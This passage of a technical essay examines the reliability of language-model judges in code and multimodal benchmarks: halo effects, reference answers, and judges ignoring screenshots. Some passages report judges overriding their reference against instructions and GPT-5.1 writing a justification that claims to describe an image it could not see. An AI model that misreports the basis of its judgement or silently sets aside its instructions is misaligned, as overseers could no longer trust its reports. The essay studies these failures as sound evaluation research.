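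A refusal to guess is harder to score. A model might reply that it can't read the screenshot and ask the user to paste the error. The reply contains nothing false but covers none of the required points, so a literal judge could give it 50 for correctness and 0 for completeness. StackEval would reject both this reply and a confident wrong answer, although the wrong answer does more harm. Some rubrics explicitly favour such replies. Under the judge prompt for Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of general chat questions, asking for clarification counts as more helpful than making assumptions when a question is ambiguous (prompt reprinted in Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024, *Style Outweighs Substance*). On a benchmark where the screenshot is clear, however, a refusal probably just means that the model couldn't read it.

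A 20-line program with one fatal line is 95% correct by line count but useless to run. It makes more sense to count the whole program as a single claim that it works.

Judges may not notice a single wrong line in an answer. Feuer and colleagues changed one important fact in each of a model's answers and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with another model's. In an answer about building a chatbot, for instance, advice to format data consistently became advice to format it inconsistently. The model's score fell by only 13%. Some of that leniency may be reasonable, because the formatting advice was one item in a long list.

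In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem more directly, using scientific claims. They gave seven judge models claims with small edits that changed either only the wording or also the meaning, for example from "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the meaning. The judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the wording-only edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. Results may differ for code, where a missing bracket is easier to spot than an overconfident claim, but swapped arguments may be harder.

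### Whether the two scores are independent

A judge might base both its correctness and completeness scores on one overall impression of an answer. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of research on model judges, reports that these judges often confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

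Scores on different criteria tend to rise and fall together. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) compared scores on five criteria across 210 attempts, and even the least correlated pair, factual integrity and presentation, had a correlation of 0.45. The total of the five scores therefore measures fewer separate qualities than it appears to, although each criterion added some information to the decision to accept or reject the work.

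Feuer and colleagues found a similar pattern, even though their prompt told judges not to mix criteria and said that completeness is irrelevant to correctness. Averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.96 for completeness and 0.88 for correctness. It was only 0.11 for conciseness, so the judges weren't simply scoring every criterion from one overall impression.

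These correlations don't prove a halo effect, because a strong model's answers are usually both more correct and more complete. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove real differences in quality from the scores that 12 judges, including Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B, gave to student essays. The raw correlations between criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After the adjustment they averaged 0.26, with large differences between judges. The adjusted correlations were higher for human raters than for the median judge. On one set of essays they were 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters and 0.19 for the median judge, and on another they were 0.53 and 0.59 against 0.37. If the same is true of code answers, a judge's correctness and completeness scores overlap but are still worth having separately.

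GPT-4o's published justifications for InfiBench-V mix correctness and completeness. Under correctness, the model called the Ruby answer "slightly verbose" and praised the Terminal answer's extra steps. Each of these answers got the same score on both criteria, though the Flutter answer did not.

The obvious precaution is to ask for each score in a separate call. To avoid halo effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main runs with cheaper judges, and again in later runs with more expensive ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a formal version of the ideal. If M(c, R)[r] is judge M's verdict on criterion r for conversation c when the prompt contains the set of criteria R, then

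M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two sets R and R′ that contain r. In other words, the correctness score should be the same whether or not the prompt also asks about completeness. Separate calls guarantee this apart from random variation, but they cost more, and a judge can still let a missing explanation lower its correctness score when it sees only that criterion.

Editing answers would reveal this. Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit should change a verdict depends on the criterion, and the same idea works for the two scores here:

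| Edit to a good answer | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove half of the required points | Should stay the same | Should fall |
| Break one line of the code | Should fall | Should stay the same |

A judge guided by one overall impression would lower both scores after either edit.

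## What a reference answer does for the judge

InfiBench-V uses the accepted Stack Overflow answer as its standard for completeness, and this reference also helps the judge, GPT-4o, assess correctness. For the Terminal question, the reference gives the web code as the cause, so GPT-4o only has to check whether the candidate answer does too. Without the reference, GPT-4o would have to find the garbled character itself. If it settled on a wrong cause, such as file permissions, it would probably reject a correct answer.

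A reference therefore lets the judge replace part of the problem-solving with comparison, but only for claims that the reference confirms or contradicts. For other claims, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, as it would without a reference. In the Terminal case, the reference didn't help the judge check the candidate's claims about extra spaces and file permissions.

### Comparing instead of solving

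The effect of a reference answer is easiest to see on questions with short answers, where the judge can decide almost every case by comparing the model's answer with the reference. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong model answer. The answers are numbers, formulas, choices or short phrases. At least two people labelled each answer, and the judges had to say whether it was right.

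Removing the reference answer lowered the accuracy of 11 of the 12 judges in this comparison by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 44% either way, apparently because it was too weak to use the reference. The smallest Qwen3 model in the test, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), was slightly more accurate with the reference (81.1%) than the largest, with 235 billion, was without it (80.2%).

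Judges can still make mistakes when they compare an answer with a reference. They have rejected answers that listed the right values in a different order or left a formula unsimplified. GPT-4o was 93.2% accurate overall but only 78.1% on equations. Code can be even harder to compare, because two programs can do the same thing with different functions, names and structure.

### The StackEval experiment

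In 2024 Shah and colleagues tested reference answers on material much closer to InfiBench-V, though without images. They took 136 questions from StackEval and one answer to each, written by GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, CodeLlama-34B or Mistral Medium. Domain experts compared each answer with the accepted Stack Overflow answer and scored it from 0 to 3, and another expert checked the scores.

Six judges then scored the same answers under four conditions: with no aid, with an instruction to reason before scoring, with the reference, and with both. The table gives the percentage of answers that the judge and the experts both accepted or both rejected, averaged over 10 runs.

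| Judge | Neither | Reasoning | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

The reference alone raised accuracy for all six judges, by 5.3 points for GPT-4 Turbo and by 0.8 to 1.6 points for the others. Reasoning alone lowered it for four judges, by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and made almost no difference to the other two. Shah and colleagues suggest that judges without a reference may overthink. A judge might, for example, work out a wrong solution and grade the answer against it. Once the judges had the reference, adding reasoning changed their accuracy by −0.6 to +2.0 points.

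InfiBench-V uses both aids, the combination that worked best for GPT-4 Turbo. However, these results give little reason to expect GPT-4o's written justifications to make its scores much more accurate.

The experiment is also too small to measure most of these differences. The paper prints an interval of ±1.8 points for GPT-4 Turbo with both aids, but this covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same 136 answers. With different questions, the result could change much more. The usual 95% margin for a proportion p measured on n items is

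1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.844 and n = 136, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. Each answer counts for 0.74 points, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.8-point gain from adding reasoning to the reference is about one answer.

A paired test, which looks only at the answers whose verdict changed, would be more sensitive because every condition used the same answers. GPT-4 Turbo's 5.3-point gain from the reference is a net improvement of about seven answers, but the published averages don't show how many verdicts the reference corrected and how many it made wrong. If it corrected eight and made one wrong, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it corrected 16 and made nine wrong, the figure would be about 23%.

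Another table in the same paper gives GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy with both aids as 86.2% instead of 84.4%. That unexplained difference is larger than the reference's effect on any of the other five judges. All six judges improved with a reference, which is some evidence that references help, but the results are not independent because the judges graded the same answers.

The experts' labels may also favour judges that were given the accepted answer, because the experts used that answer as their standard. If an accepted answer was wrong, the experts and the judge could make the same mistake, and that would count as agreement.

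### Which judges benefit, and how they should use the reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on general instructions. The judges were 11 open-weight models, none larger than Qwen2.5-72B. Each judge had to pick the answer people preferred in each of 1,385 pairs, sometimes with a reference answer written by GPT-4o.

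The team's best prompt without a reference reached 73.7% accuracy, and its best prompt with one reached 79.1%. Average agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. The gain in accuracy matters because higher agreement alone would prove little, since judges that share a wrong reference can agree on a wrong verdict.

Weaker judges gained the most from a reference. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B went only from 85.6% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, its accuracy rose from 86.8% to 87.6%. In a separate test of pointwise judging, which InfiBench-V uses, a reference raised the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from 80.0% to 81.7%. Strong judges may therefore gain little from a reference on questions they can already answer.

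The instructions for using the reference made a large difference. An older prompt that included GPT-4o's reference but had few instructions for using it reached only 74.0% with the 11 judges. The best prompt instructed the judges to check facts against the reference and to treat it as an example of a successful response.

In a third prompt, Shi and colleagues asked the judges which answer was more similar to the reference. The 11 weaker judges did fairly well with this prompt, at 77.7% accuracy, but GPT-4o was less accurate with it (84.6%) than with no reference at all (86.8%). Shi and colleagues don't explain the drop. One likely reason is that GPT-4o could already recognise good answers that differed from the reference, and the instruction to look for similarity made it mark them down.

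This is a concern for SWE-QA, whose prompt tells the judge to lower the score for any deviation from the reference. StackEval uses the reference more sensibly. Its prompt has the judge first work out the core requirements from the question and the reference, then check whether the candidate answer meets them.

### Judging code without a reference

*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing the reference answer affects judges of code. The judges decided whether programs were correct, and the reference was a solution in code. The programs came from three benchmarks. HumanEval-X has introductory tasks in five languages, BigCodeBench has practical Python tasks that use 139 libraries, and the APPS sample has 100 competition problems. The table shows the accuracy of several judges that used no special judging method, first with the reference and then without it.

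| Judge | HumanEval-X | BigCodeBench | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.4 → 88.6 | 75.7 → 71.1 | 78 → 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.2 → 82.4 | 72.4 → 71.1 | 65 → 61 |
| QwQ-32B | 73.0 → 68.2 | 51.0 → 51.1 | 60 → 69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.7 → 67.0 | 63.3 → 46.8 | 62 → 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 → 63.3 | 43.2 → 34.0 | 56 → 58 |

The losses vary widely. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B lost nothing on the introductory tasks but 16.5 points on BigCodeBench, perhaps because the reference showed it how to call libraries it didn't know well. Stack Overflow questions often depend on the same kind of knowledge. The APPS results show no clear pattern, and QwQ-32B did better without the reference. Some of this is noise, since there are only 100 problems, but a competition problem can have several quite different solutions, so comparing an answer with one of them may not help much.

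Wang and colleagues designed their own method, MCTS-Judge, to give the judge other evidence. It splits the task into smaller checks, such as whether the code covers every required function. GPT-4o writes test cases from the problem statement, and the judge traces the code line by line, without running it, to predict its output. The method then searches for a chain of checks whose verdict matches the result of these simulated tests.

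This makes the reference less important. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, MCTS-Judge's accuracy on HumanEval-X fell by 5.2 points without the reference, compared with 14.7 points for CodeJudge, an earlier method that prompts the judge in two stages. Wang and colleagues call the loss minimal, but with Codestral-22B as the judge, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell from 68.8% to 52.4%. Some tasks in that benchmark, such as drawing, have no simple output to predict, so MCTS-Judge has to replace the simulated tests with a simulated discussion. Many InfiBench-V questions would have the same problem.

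A judge can also write its own reference before grading. In Shi and colleagues' test, this raised the 11 judges' accuracy only from 72.3% to 73.3%. The small gain makes sense, because a model that can't solve a problem will probably write a bad reference for it.

Research on finance questions has found similar results. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the 2025 paper *No Free Labels*, reports that judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and that good human-written references greatly improved their agreement with human graders. The study used 1,200 labelled model responses. Hugging Face's *No Free Labels* collection includes examples, such as an answer comparing three ways to report one company's stake in another. A judge without knowledge of the accounting rules can't work them out from the answer, just as a judge of code can't work out how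 an unfamiliar library behaves.

### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can grade by its own answer to a question even when it is given a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones for factual questions from four datasets.

One question asks what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the replacement is "glaciers". The team wrote a candidate answer to match each reference and tested all four combinations. The judge had to decide whether the candidate was correct according to the given reference, so with the replacement it should accept "glaciers" and reject "volcanoes".

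Some replacements, like this one, were plausible answers from GPT-5. Others were random answers of the same general type from elsewhere in the dataset, and could be absurd. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with the original references and with the replacements.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
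| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 → 56.7 | 98.7 → 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 |

GPT-4o scored 49.8%, close to chance, because it rejected most answers whether or not they matched the reference. With random replacements, it correctly rejected 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the reference but accepted only 14.0% of those that matched it. GPT-5 correctly rejected 91.8% and correctly accepted 98.8%.

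The judges could follow the instructions when the reference matched their own answer. Lee and colleagues also replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer to the question, and on one of the datasets accuracy stayed almost as high as with the original reference. Judges also followed replacement references more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where they probably favored their own answers less strongly.

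Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. With random replacements on SciQ, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2 points. In all 50 cases the team read where reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, GPT-4o explicitly prioritized its own knowledge over the reference. With plausible replacements, however, reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8 points.

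These numbers don't transfer directly to code. An accepted Stack Overflow answer is rarely absurd, so the plausible replacements are the better comparison. With these, GPT-4o lost between 8.4 and 22.0 points across the four datasets, and GPT-5 lost at most 1.3. A code answer also contains many claims, so a conflict over one of them might lower the score without reversing the verdict. Judges of code answers probably don't simply compare two texts either, and older judges such as GPT-4o may not follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. GPT-5's results suggest that the stronger judges of late 2026 would follow the reference more closely, which makes the quality of the reference more important.

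### Outdated, short and one-sided references

An accepted answer can become outdated. If the question names a software version, as the Ruby question does, the old answer remains a good reference. Otherwise, a model's up-to-date answer may contradict it. For example, the usual fix for a certain form error in Angular, a web app framework, was to add a module to the file app.module.ts, but a user in StackUnseen, StackEval's companion set of recent questions, points out that their Angular 17 project has no such file. A judge with an older reference could reject an answer that gives the current fix. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk in InfiBench-V by selecting recent questions. StackEval's questions date from 2018 to 2023, and each accepted answer needed only one upvote.

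Accepted answers can also be very short. Shah and colleagues note that the Stack Overflow community prefers concise answers focused on code. Such an answer may be ideal for the person who asked, but it is a weak standard for completeness because it often leaves out the explanation. It also gives the judge less to check a long model answer against, as in the Terminal case.

Even a correct and detailed reference usually shows only one solution. One StackEval question is about the best current way to find the highest price in a list in Rust. One solution goes through the list and keeps the larger number at each step. Another uses `total_cmp`, a comparison function that Rust added in 2022. Both work on ordinary prices, but if an entry is "not a number" (NaN), the first solution ignores it and the second can return it as the maximum. A judge shouldn't reject the second solution just because the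 reference uses the first, but it should account for this difference if the list could contain NaN.

Using several references instead of one helped only slightly in Shi and colleagues' tests. When the judges graded each pair once per reference and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Putting three references into a single prompt was worse than using one, although the prompts were also worded differently. The references for these general instructions may have been too similar to add much. The gain could be larger for code if the references show substantially different solutions.

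The quality of the reference had a modest effect in the same study. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy was 85.6% with references from GPT-4o, 83.4% with references from the much weaker Tulu-2-7B, and 83.2% with no reference. On average, the weaker model's references barely helped this judge.

Human editing helped a little more. An expert revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for 319 difficult pairs, without seeing the answers the judges would grade. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 86.7% to 88.6%. GPT-4o's gain probably overstates the benefit of editing, because the team chose 23 cases that GPT-4o had got wrong, so its score on them could only improve. Still, checking the references behind surprising verdicts seems a good use of an expert's time.

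### Whether a judge should follow a reference it believes is wrong

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference answer even when the two disagree. If a benchmark defines correctness as agreement with the reference, a judge that substitutes its own answer no longer measures correctness in that sense. The judge's knowledge may also be out of date, especially about software released after its training. A fixed reference applies the same standard to every model, whereas a judge's own assessment may change from one run to the next. It is also much easier to find and correct a bad reference than to find every case in which a judge ignored a good one without reporting it.

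The argument against always following the reference is that programmers need code that works, and an accepted answer is only evidence of what works. GPT-4o did not follow its instructions when it rejected the absurd replacements, but it was factually correct. A judge that always follows the reference would also reward models that repeat a well-known wrong answer from their training data and penalise models that correct it.

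Whether the judge should follow a reference it disagrees with depends on how often the judge is right in such cases. Suppose 5 of 100 references are wrong, and the judge disputes 10 references, including 4 of the wrong ones. If it always follows the reference, it uses a wrong standard on 5 questions. If it always follows its own view, it corrects 4 wrong references but rejects 6 good ones and misses 1 wrong one, so it uses a wrong standard on 7. Overriding the reference is better only if more than half of the judge's objections are justified.

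For code, a judge can often do better than either by reporting its objection and leaving the decision to a person. In the example, an expert would check 10 references instead of 100, and only one wrong reference would remain. The benchmark's builders could then correct the disputed references and regrade every model by the same standard. InfiBench-V prompts the judge only for justifications and scores, but a separate field for suspected errors in the reference would be easy to add.

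## Whether the judge uses the screenshot

In a grading task, an image can be part of the question, such as a screenshot of an error message or a broken layout, or it can show what the answer's code produces, such as a chart or a web page. A judge has to look at a rendered web page to grade it. When the screenshot is part of the question, the judge also has the question's text, the candidate answer and often a reference answer, so it may reach a reasonable score without looking at the image.

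### How a judge can grade without looking

Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a web page whose menu opens behind a photo, and writes only "Why does this happen?" Nobody could answer that without the screenshot. The accepted answer explains that the menu needs a higher z-index, the setting that decides which element lies on top. A judge can work out roughly what the screenshot shows from that explanation alone, and can then accept candidate answers that recommend the same setting and reject one that attributes the problem to the photo's file format. The candidate answers also reveal what the screenshot shows, because many begin by describing the problem.

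In InfiBench-V's selection process, GPT-4o filtered out questions that a model could answer from the text alone. But the judge has more text than the model that answers, so a question can pass this filter even if a judge could grade its answers without the image.

A judge can grade from the text alone when the reference is enough to check every claim in the candidate answer. It needs the screenshot when the candidate makes a claim that can't be checked any other way. For example, a candidate might add that the photo is too tall and also covers the page's footer. The reference doesn't mention the footer, so a judge that doesn't look at the screenshot has to go by how plausible the claim sounds.

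### Removing the image

The simplest test is to take the image away and see how much worse the judge gets. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues did this in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), using pairs of answers to questions about pictures. The judge had to pick the answer that people preferred, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pairs came from two benchmarks: MLLM-as-a-Judge, which has 7,756 pairs on tasks such as describing photos and reading charts, and VL-RewardBench, which has 1,247 pairs chosen because smaller models got them wrong. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the image and then without it.

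| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45 → 65.46 | 61.12 → 57.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92 → 64.94 | 56.25 → 53.71 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.28 → 62.46 | 59.46 → 55.44 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 58.95 → 59.96 | 48.83 → 46.31 |

Without the image, GPT-4o lost only 1 point on the first benchmark and 3.2 on the second, while LLaVA-1.6 did slightly better on the first.

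The figures are net changes, so they don't quite prove Zou and colleagues' conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images. GPT-4o's loss of 1 point amounts to about 77 pairs. The image might have changed only those 77 verdicts, or it might have corrected 500 and made 423 others wrong. A judge that uses every image but often misreads it would also show a small loss. We can safely conclude only that the image did little to make the verdicts more accurate, and that the text alone was enough to predict many human preferences.

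### Informativeness bias

If the judges weren't relying much on the image, they must have been choosing by something in the text. Zou and colleagues identify it as informativeness, meaning how much an answer adds to a minimal reply through explanations, facts, context or examples. In one of their cases, a user asks for the name of a park in a photo. One answer correctly says that the photo doesn't show the name, while the other invents a name and says it is written on a bench. The judge picked the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the name wasn't visible.

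To measure this informativeness bias, the team first had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. On 100 pairs from each benchmark, GPT-4o's choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. The bias is then a difference between two accuracies:

IB = A(more informative answer is better) − A(less informative answer is better)

Here A is the judge's accuracy, and people's preferences define which answer is better. A judge that is equally accurate in both situations has a bias of 0. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o judged 85.3% of pairs correctly when people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they preferred the plainer one, a bias of 59.0 points. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 52.9 for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B.

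Overall accuracy hides this weakness because people preferred the plainer answer in only 32% of the pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3, or about 66%. If people had preferred the plainer answer in half the pairs, it would fall to about 56%.

The measured bias probably overstates the problem somewhat. The judging prompt listed depth and level of detail among its criteria, so the judges were partly following instructions. Errors in the human labels also inflate the measured bias. If an annotator wrongly prefers the plainer answer, a judge that chooses correctly is marked wrong, and this happens on the pairs where judges look worst. Zou and colleagues found many such errors and corrected by hand the ones they noticed. InfiBench-V's prompt asks for completeness rather than depth, which could have a similar effect if the judge takes extra detail as a sign of completeness.

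More informative answers are usually longer, so the bias could be a preference for length. To test this, the team had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or padding its content, without adding information. They kept only pairs whose answers then differed in length by at most five words.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, bias before → after | VL-RewardBench, bias before → after |
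|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 44.6 | 58.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 → 33.7 | 31.6 → 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 → 40.2 | 55.4 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 60.2 → 36.7 | 60.6 → 42.3 |

Most of the bias remained, so length explains only part of it. But some of the rest may come from the padding itself, since the padded answer was usually the less informative one and a judge may have marked it down for repetition.

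Two further results suggest that the judges used some evidence from the image, though they apparently gave it too little weight. The image improved accuracy more in pairs where people preferred the plainer answer, which is where a judge most needs to check facts against the picture. Removing the image also strengthened the bias by up to 18.6 points.

### How BIRCH corrects for it

Zou and colleagues designed a remedy called BIRCH, which makes the judge correct the answers before it compares them. It has three steps:

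1. The judge checks each answer against the image. It fixes mistakes, removes claims that the image doesn't support and notes why. In one example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the exact model is uncertain.
2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into one text, called the anchor, and keeps the valid details from both.
3. In a separate call, the judge compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

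The table shows the effect on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent for the accuracies and points for the bias.

| Judge | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the plainer answer is better | Informativeness bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
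| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight judges and both benchmarks. The gains are large for such a simple change, but GPT-4o still chose wrongly in more than half of the pairs where the plainer answer was better. In a test with one small model, BIRCH also took about twice as long, 7.47 seconds per pair instead of 3.87.

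The anchor works better than a reference that the judge writes itself. When GPT-4o first answered the question and then used its answer as the reference, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.1%. It got better at rejecting false details but also rejected true ones that its answer left out. For a question about red street signs, it marked down the better answer for mentioning where the signs stood. The anchor avoids this because it starts from the candidates' details.

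Like GPT-4o's short reference, a short accepted answer from Stack Overflow leaves out details that a good candidate might include, so it could cause the same problem. A version of BIRCH for InfiBench-V could have the judge correct a single candidate against the screenshot, then compare the candidate with the corrected text. Zou and colleagues tested BIRCH only on pairs, so its effect on single scores is unknown.

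BIRCH also can't help when the judge misreads the image. In a question about a bar chart of social-media likes, one answer gave the correct figure of 5,200 million and the other gave 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong figure into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. Many programming questions with screenshots depend on a detail just as small, such as a version number or a missing bracket.

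### Black images and unrelated images

Pairwise tests show which answer a judge prefers, but InfiBench-V's judge gives scores. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested how scores change when part of the input is missing or wrong. Its 1,804 samples, built from 29 existing benchmarks, each contain a question, an image and a model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions meant to require both text and image, and human reviewers checked them. Each of 26 judge models then scored the answers from 1 to 10, once with the original input and once after one of nine changes that left the answer the same.

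Five of the changes should lower the score:

- a black image in place of the real one
- no question
- a black image and no question
- an unrelated question
- an unrelated image.

The other four should not change the score. They add a description of the image to the question, add an irrelevant image to a text-only question, alter the image's appearance (for example by rotating it or changing its brightness), or print words from the question on the image.

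For the changes that should lower the score, the team calculates the Bias-Deviation. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, then for each answer with y above 1

BD = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1),

and the published figure is the average over all such answers. The denominator is the largest possible fall. If a score drops from 9 to 7, the Bias-Deviation is 2/8 = 0.25. If it drops from 9 to 1, the result is 1, and if it stays the same or rises, the result is 0. A high value is therefore good here, despite the name.

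For the harmless changes, the measure is 1 minus the change in score divided by the largest possible change in either direction. The same drop from 9 to 7 would give 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, and a judge whose score stayed the same would get 1. Most judges did well, with averages between 0.84 and 0.91 for the four changes.

The results for missing and unrelated images varied much more. The table shows the Bias-Deviation for some of the judges.

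| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with thinking | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without thinking | 0.539 | 0.973 | 0.838 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

For an answer that first scored 9, Gemini 3 Pro's Bias-Deviation of 0.912 means a fall of about 7.3 points, and GPT-5.1's 0.192 means a fall of about 1.5. Gemini 3 Pro therefore almost always gave a much lower score when the image was black, while GPT-5.1 usually gave nearly the same score. GPT-5.1 did detect mismatched text, with a Bias-Deviation of 1.0 when the question was unrelated to the answer.

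GPT-5.1's written justification for one of its verdicts was misleading. The question was about adding up numbers along a spiral in a picture, and GPT-5.1 gave the answer 10 out of 10 with both the real picture and a black one. With the black picture, it still described which numbers came last on the spiral "in the image", although it could only have taken them from the answer. A reader who checked the justification without the picture would have found nothing wrong with it.

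A judge might also give a high score to an answer about a black image because it treats the image as having failed to load and doesn't penalize the answer. GPT-5.1's scores changed just as little when the question was also missing, which fits this explanation. The results with unrelated images fit it less well, because those images contradicted the answer.

Lee, Park and Im also let three judges reply "N/A" when they couldn't evaluate an answer. GPT-5 mini did so in 87.3% of cases when given a black image and no question, but in only 8.8% when given a black image with the question. The first result shows that it could abstain, so in most of the cases with a question it apparently didn't treat the image as necessary, although the team had designed the questions to require it.

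Better prompts helped somewhat. A simple instruction to check the question, image and answer raised GPT-5 mini's Bias-Deviation from 0.111 to 0.225 with a black image and from 0.183 to 0.315 with an unrelated image. A more detailed instruction to work out what to check, inspect each part separately and then combine the findings raised it to 0.372 and 0.399 respectively. But the detailed prompt also made GPT-5 mini less reliable in other respects. Its reaction to an unrelated question fell from 0.995 to 0.852, and harmless changes affected its scores slightly more. InfiBench-V's prompt contains only the simple kind of instruction, so it could probably be improved.

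### Failing to see and failing to apply

A judge that approves a false claim about an image may have misread the image, or it may have read it correctly but not used that information. Fixing a misreading requires a model with better vision or a sharper screenshot, while a judge that read the image correctly may only need a better prompt or training.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to separate errors caused by poor vision from those caused by anchoring, in which the judge relies on the answer's description instead of its own perception. They took correct answers to questions about images and changed only a visual detail, such as a colour, a count or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. When a judge failed to prefer the correct version, they asked the same model about the image directly. They attributed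 the error to poor vision if the model got the direct question wrong, and to anchoring if it got it right.

| Judge | Poor vision | Anchoring | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

More than half of the errors happened even though the model could answer the question about the image. The judges did better when the changed answer also contained faulty reasoning, since they could then reject it from the text alone.

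GPT-4o made a similar mistake in one of Zou and colleagues' examples. The question was about the text at the top of the left page of an open book. A long, wrong answer placed that text on the right page. As a judge, GPT-4o repeated this error and rejected the correct answer. When asked directly, it read the text on the left page correctly.

Some of the errors attributed to anchoring could be ordinary misreadings, because models can read the same image differently on different occasions. If a model misread a random 20% of images each time, it would read an image correctly when asked directly but misread it while judging in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases. The two judges in the table are also small models, so the proportions may not apply to GPT-4o or newer models.

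Park and colleagues then trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B on about 3,000 sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with both visual and reasoning errors. The judge received a full reward for ranking them in that order and a partial reward for a nearly correct order. Errors due to poor vision fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. Errors due to anchoring fell more, from 14.1% to 7.6%, which suggests that training can teach a judge to use visual information it already detects.

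A prompt can also force the judge to look before it reads too far. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, start from evidence that models pay less attention to an image as they write more text. A judge that writes a long justification before giving a score may therefore be paying the image very little attention by the time it decides. In their method, the judge works in five steps:

1. It describes what the images show.
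2. It lists the claims in each answer that it can check.
3. It compares each claim with its own description.
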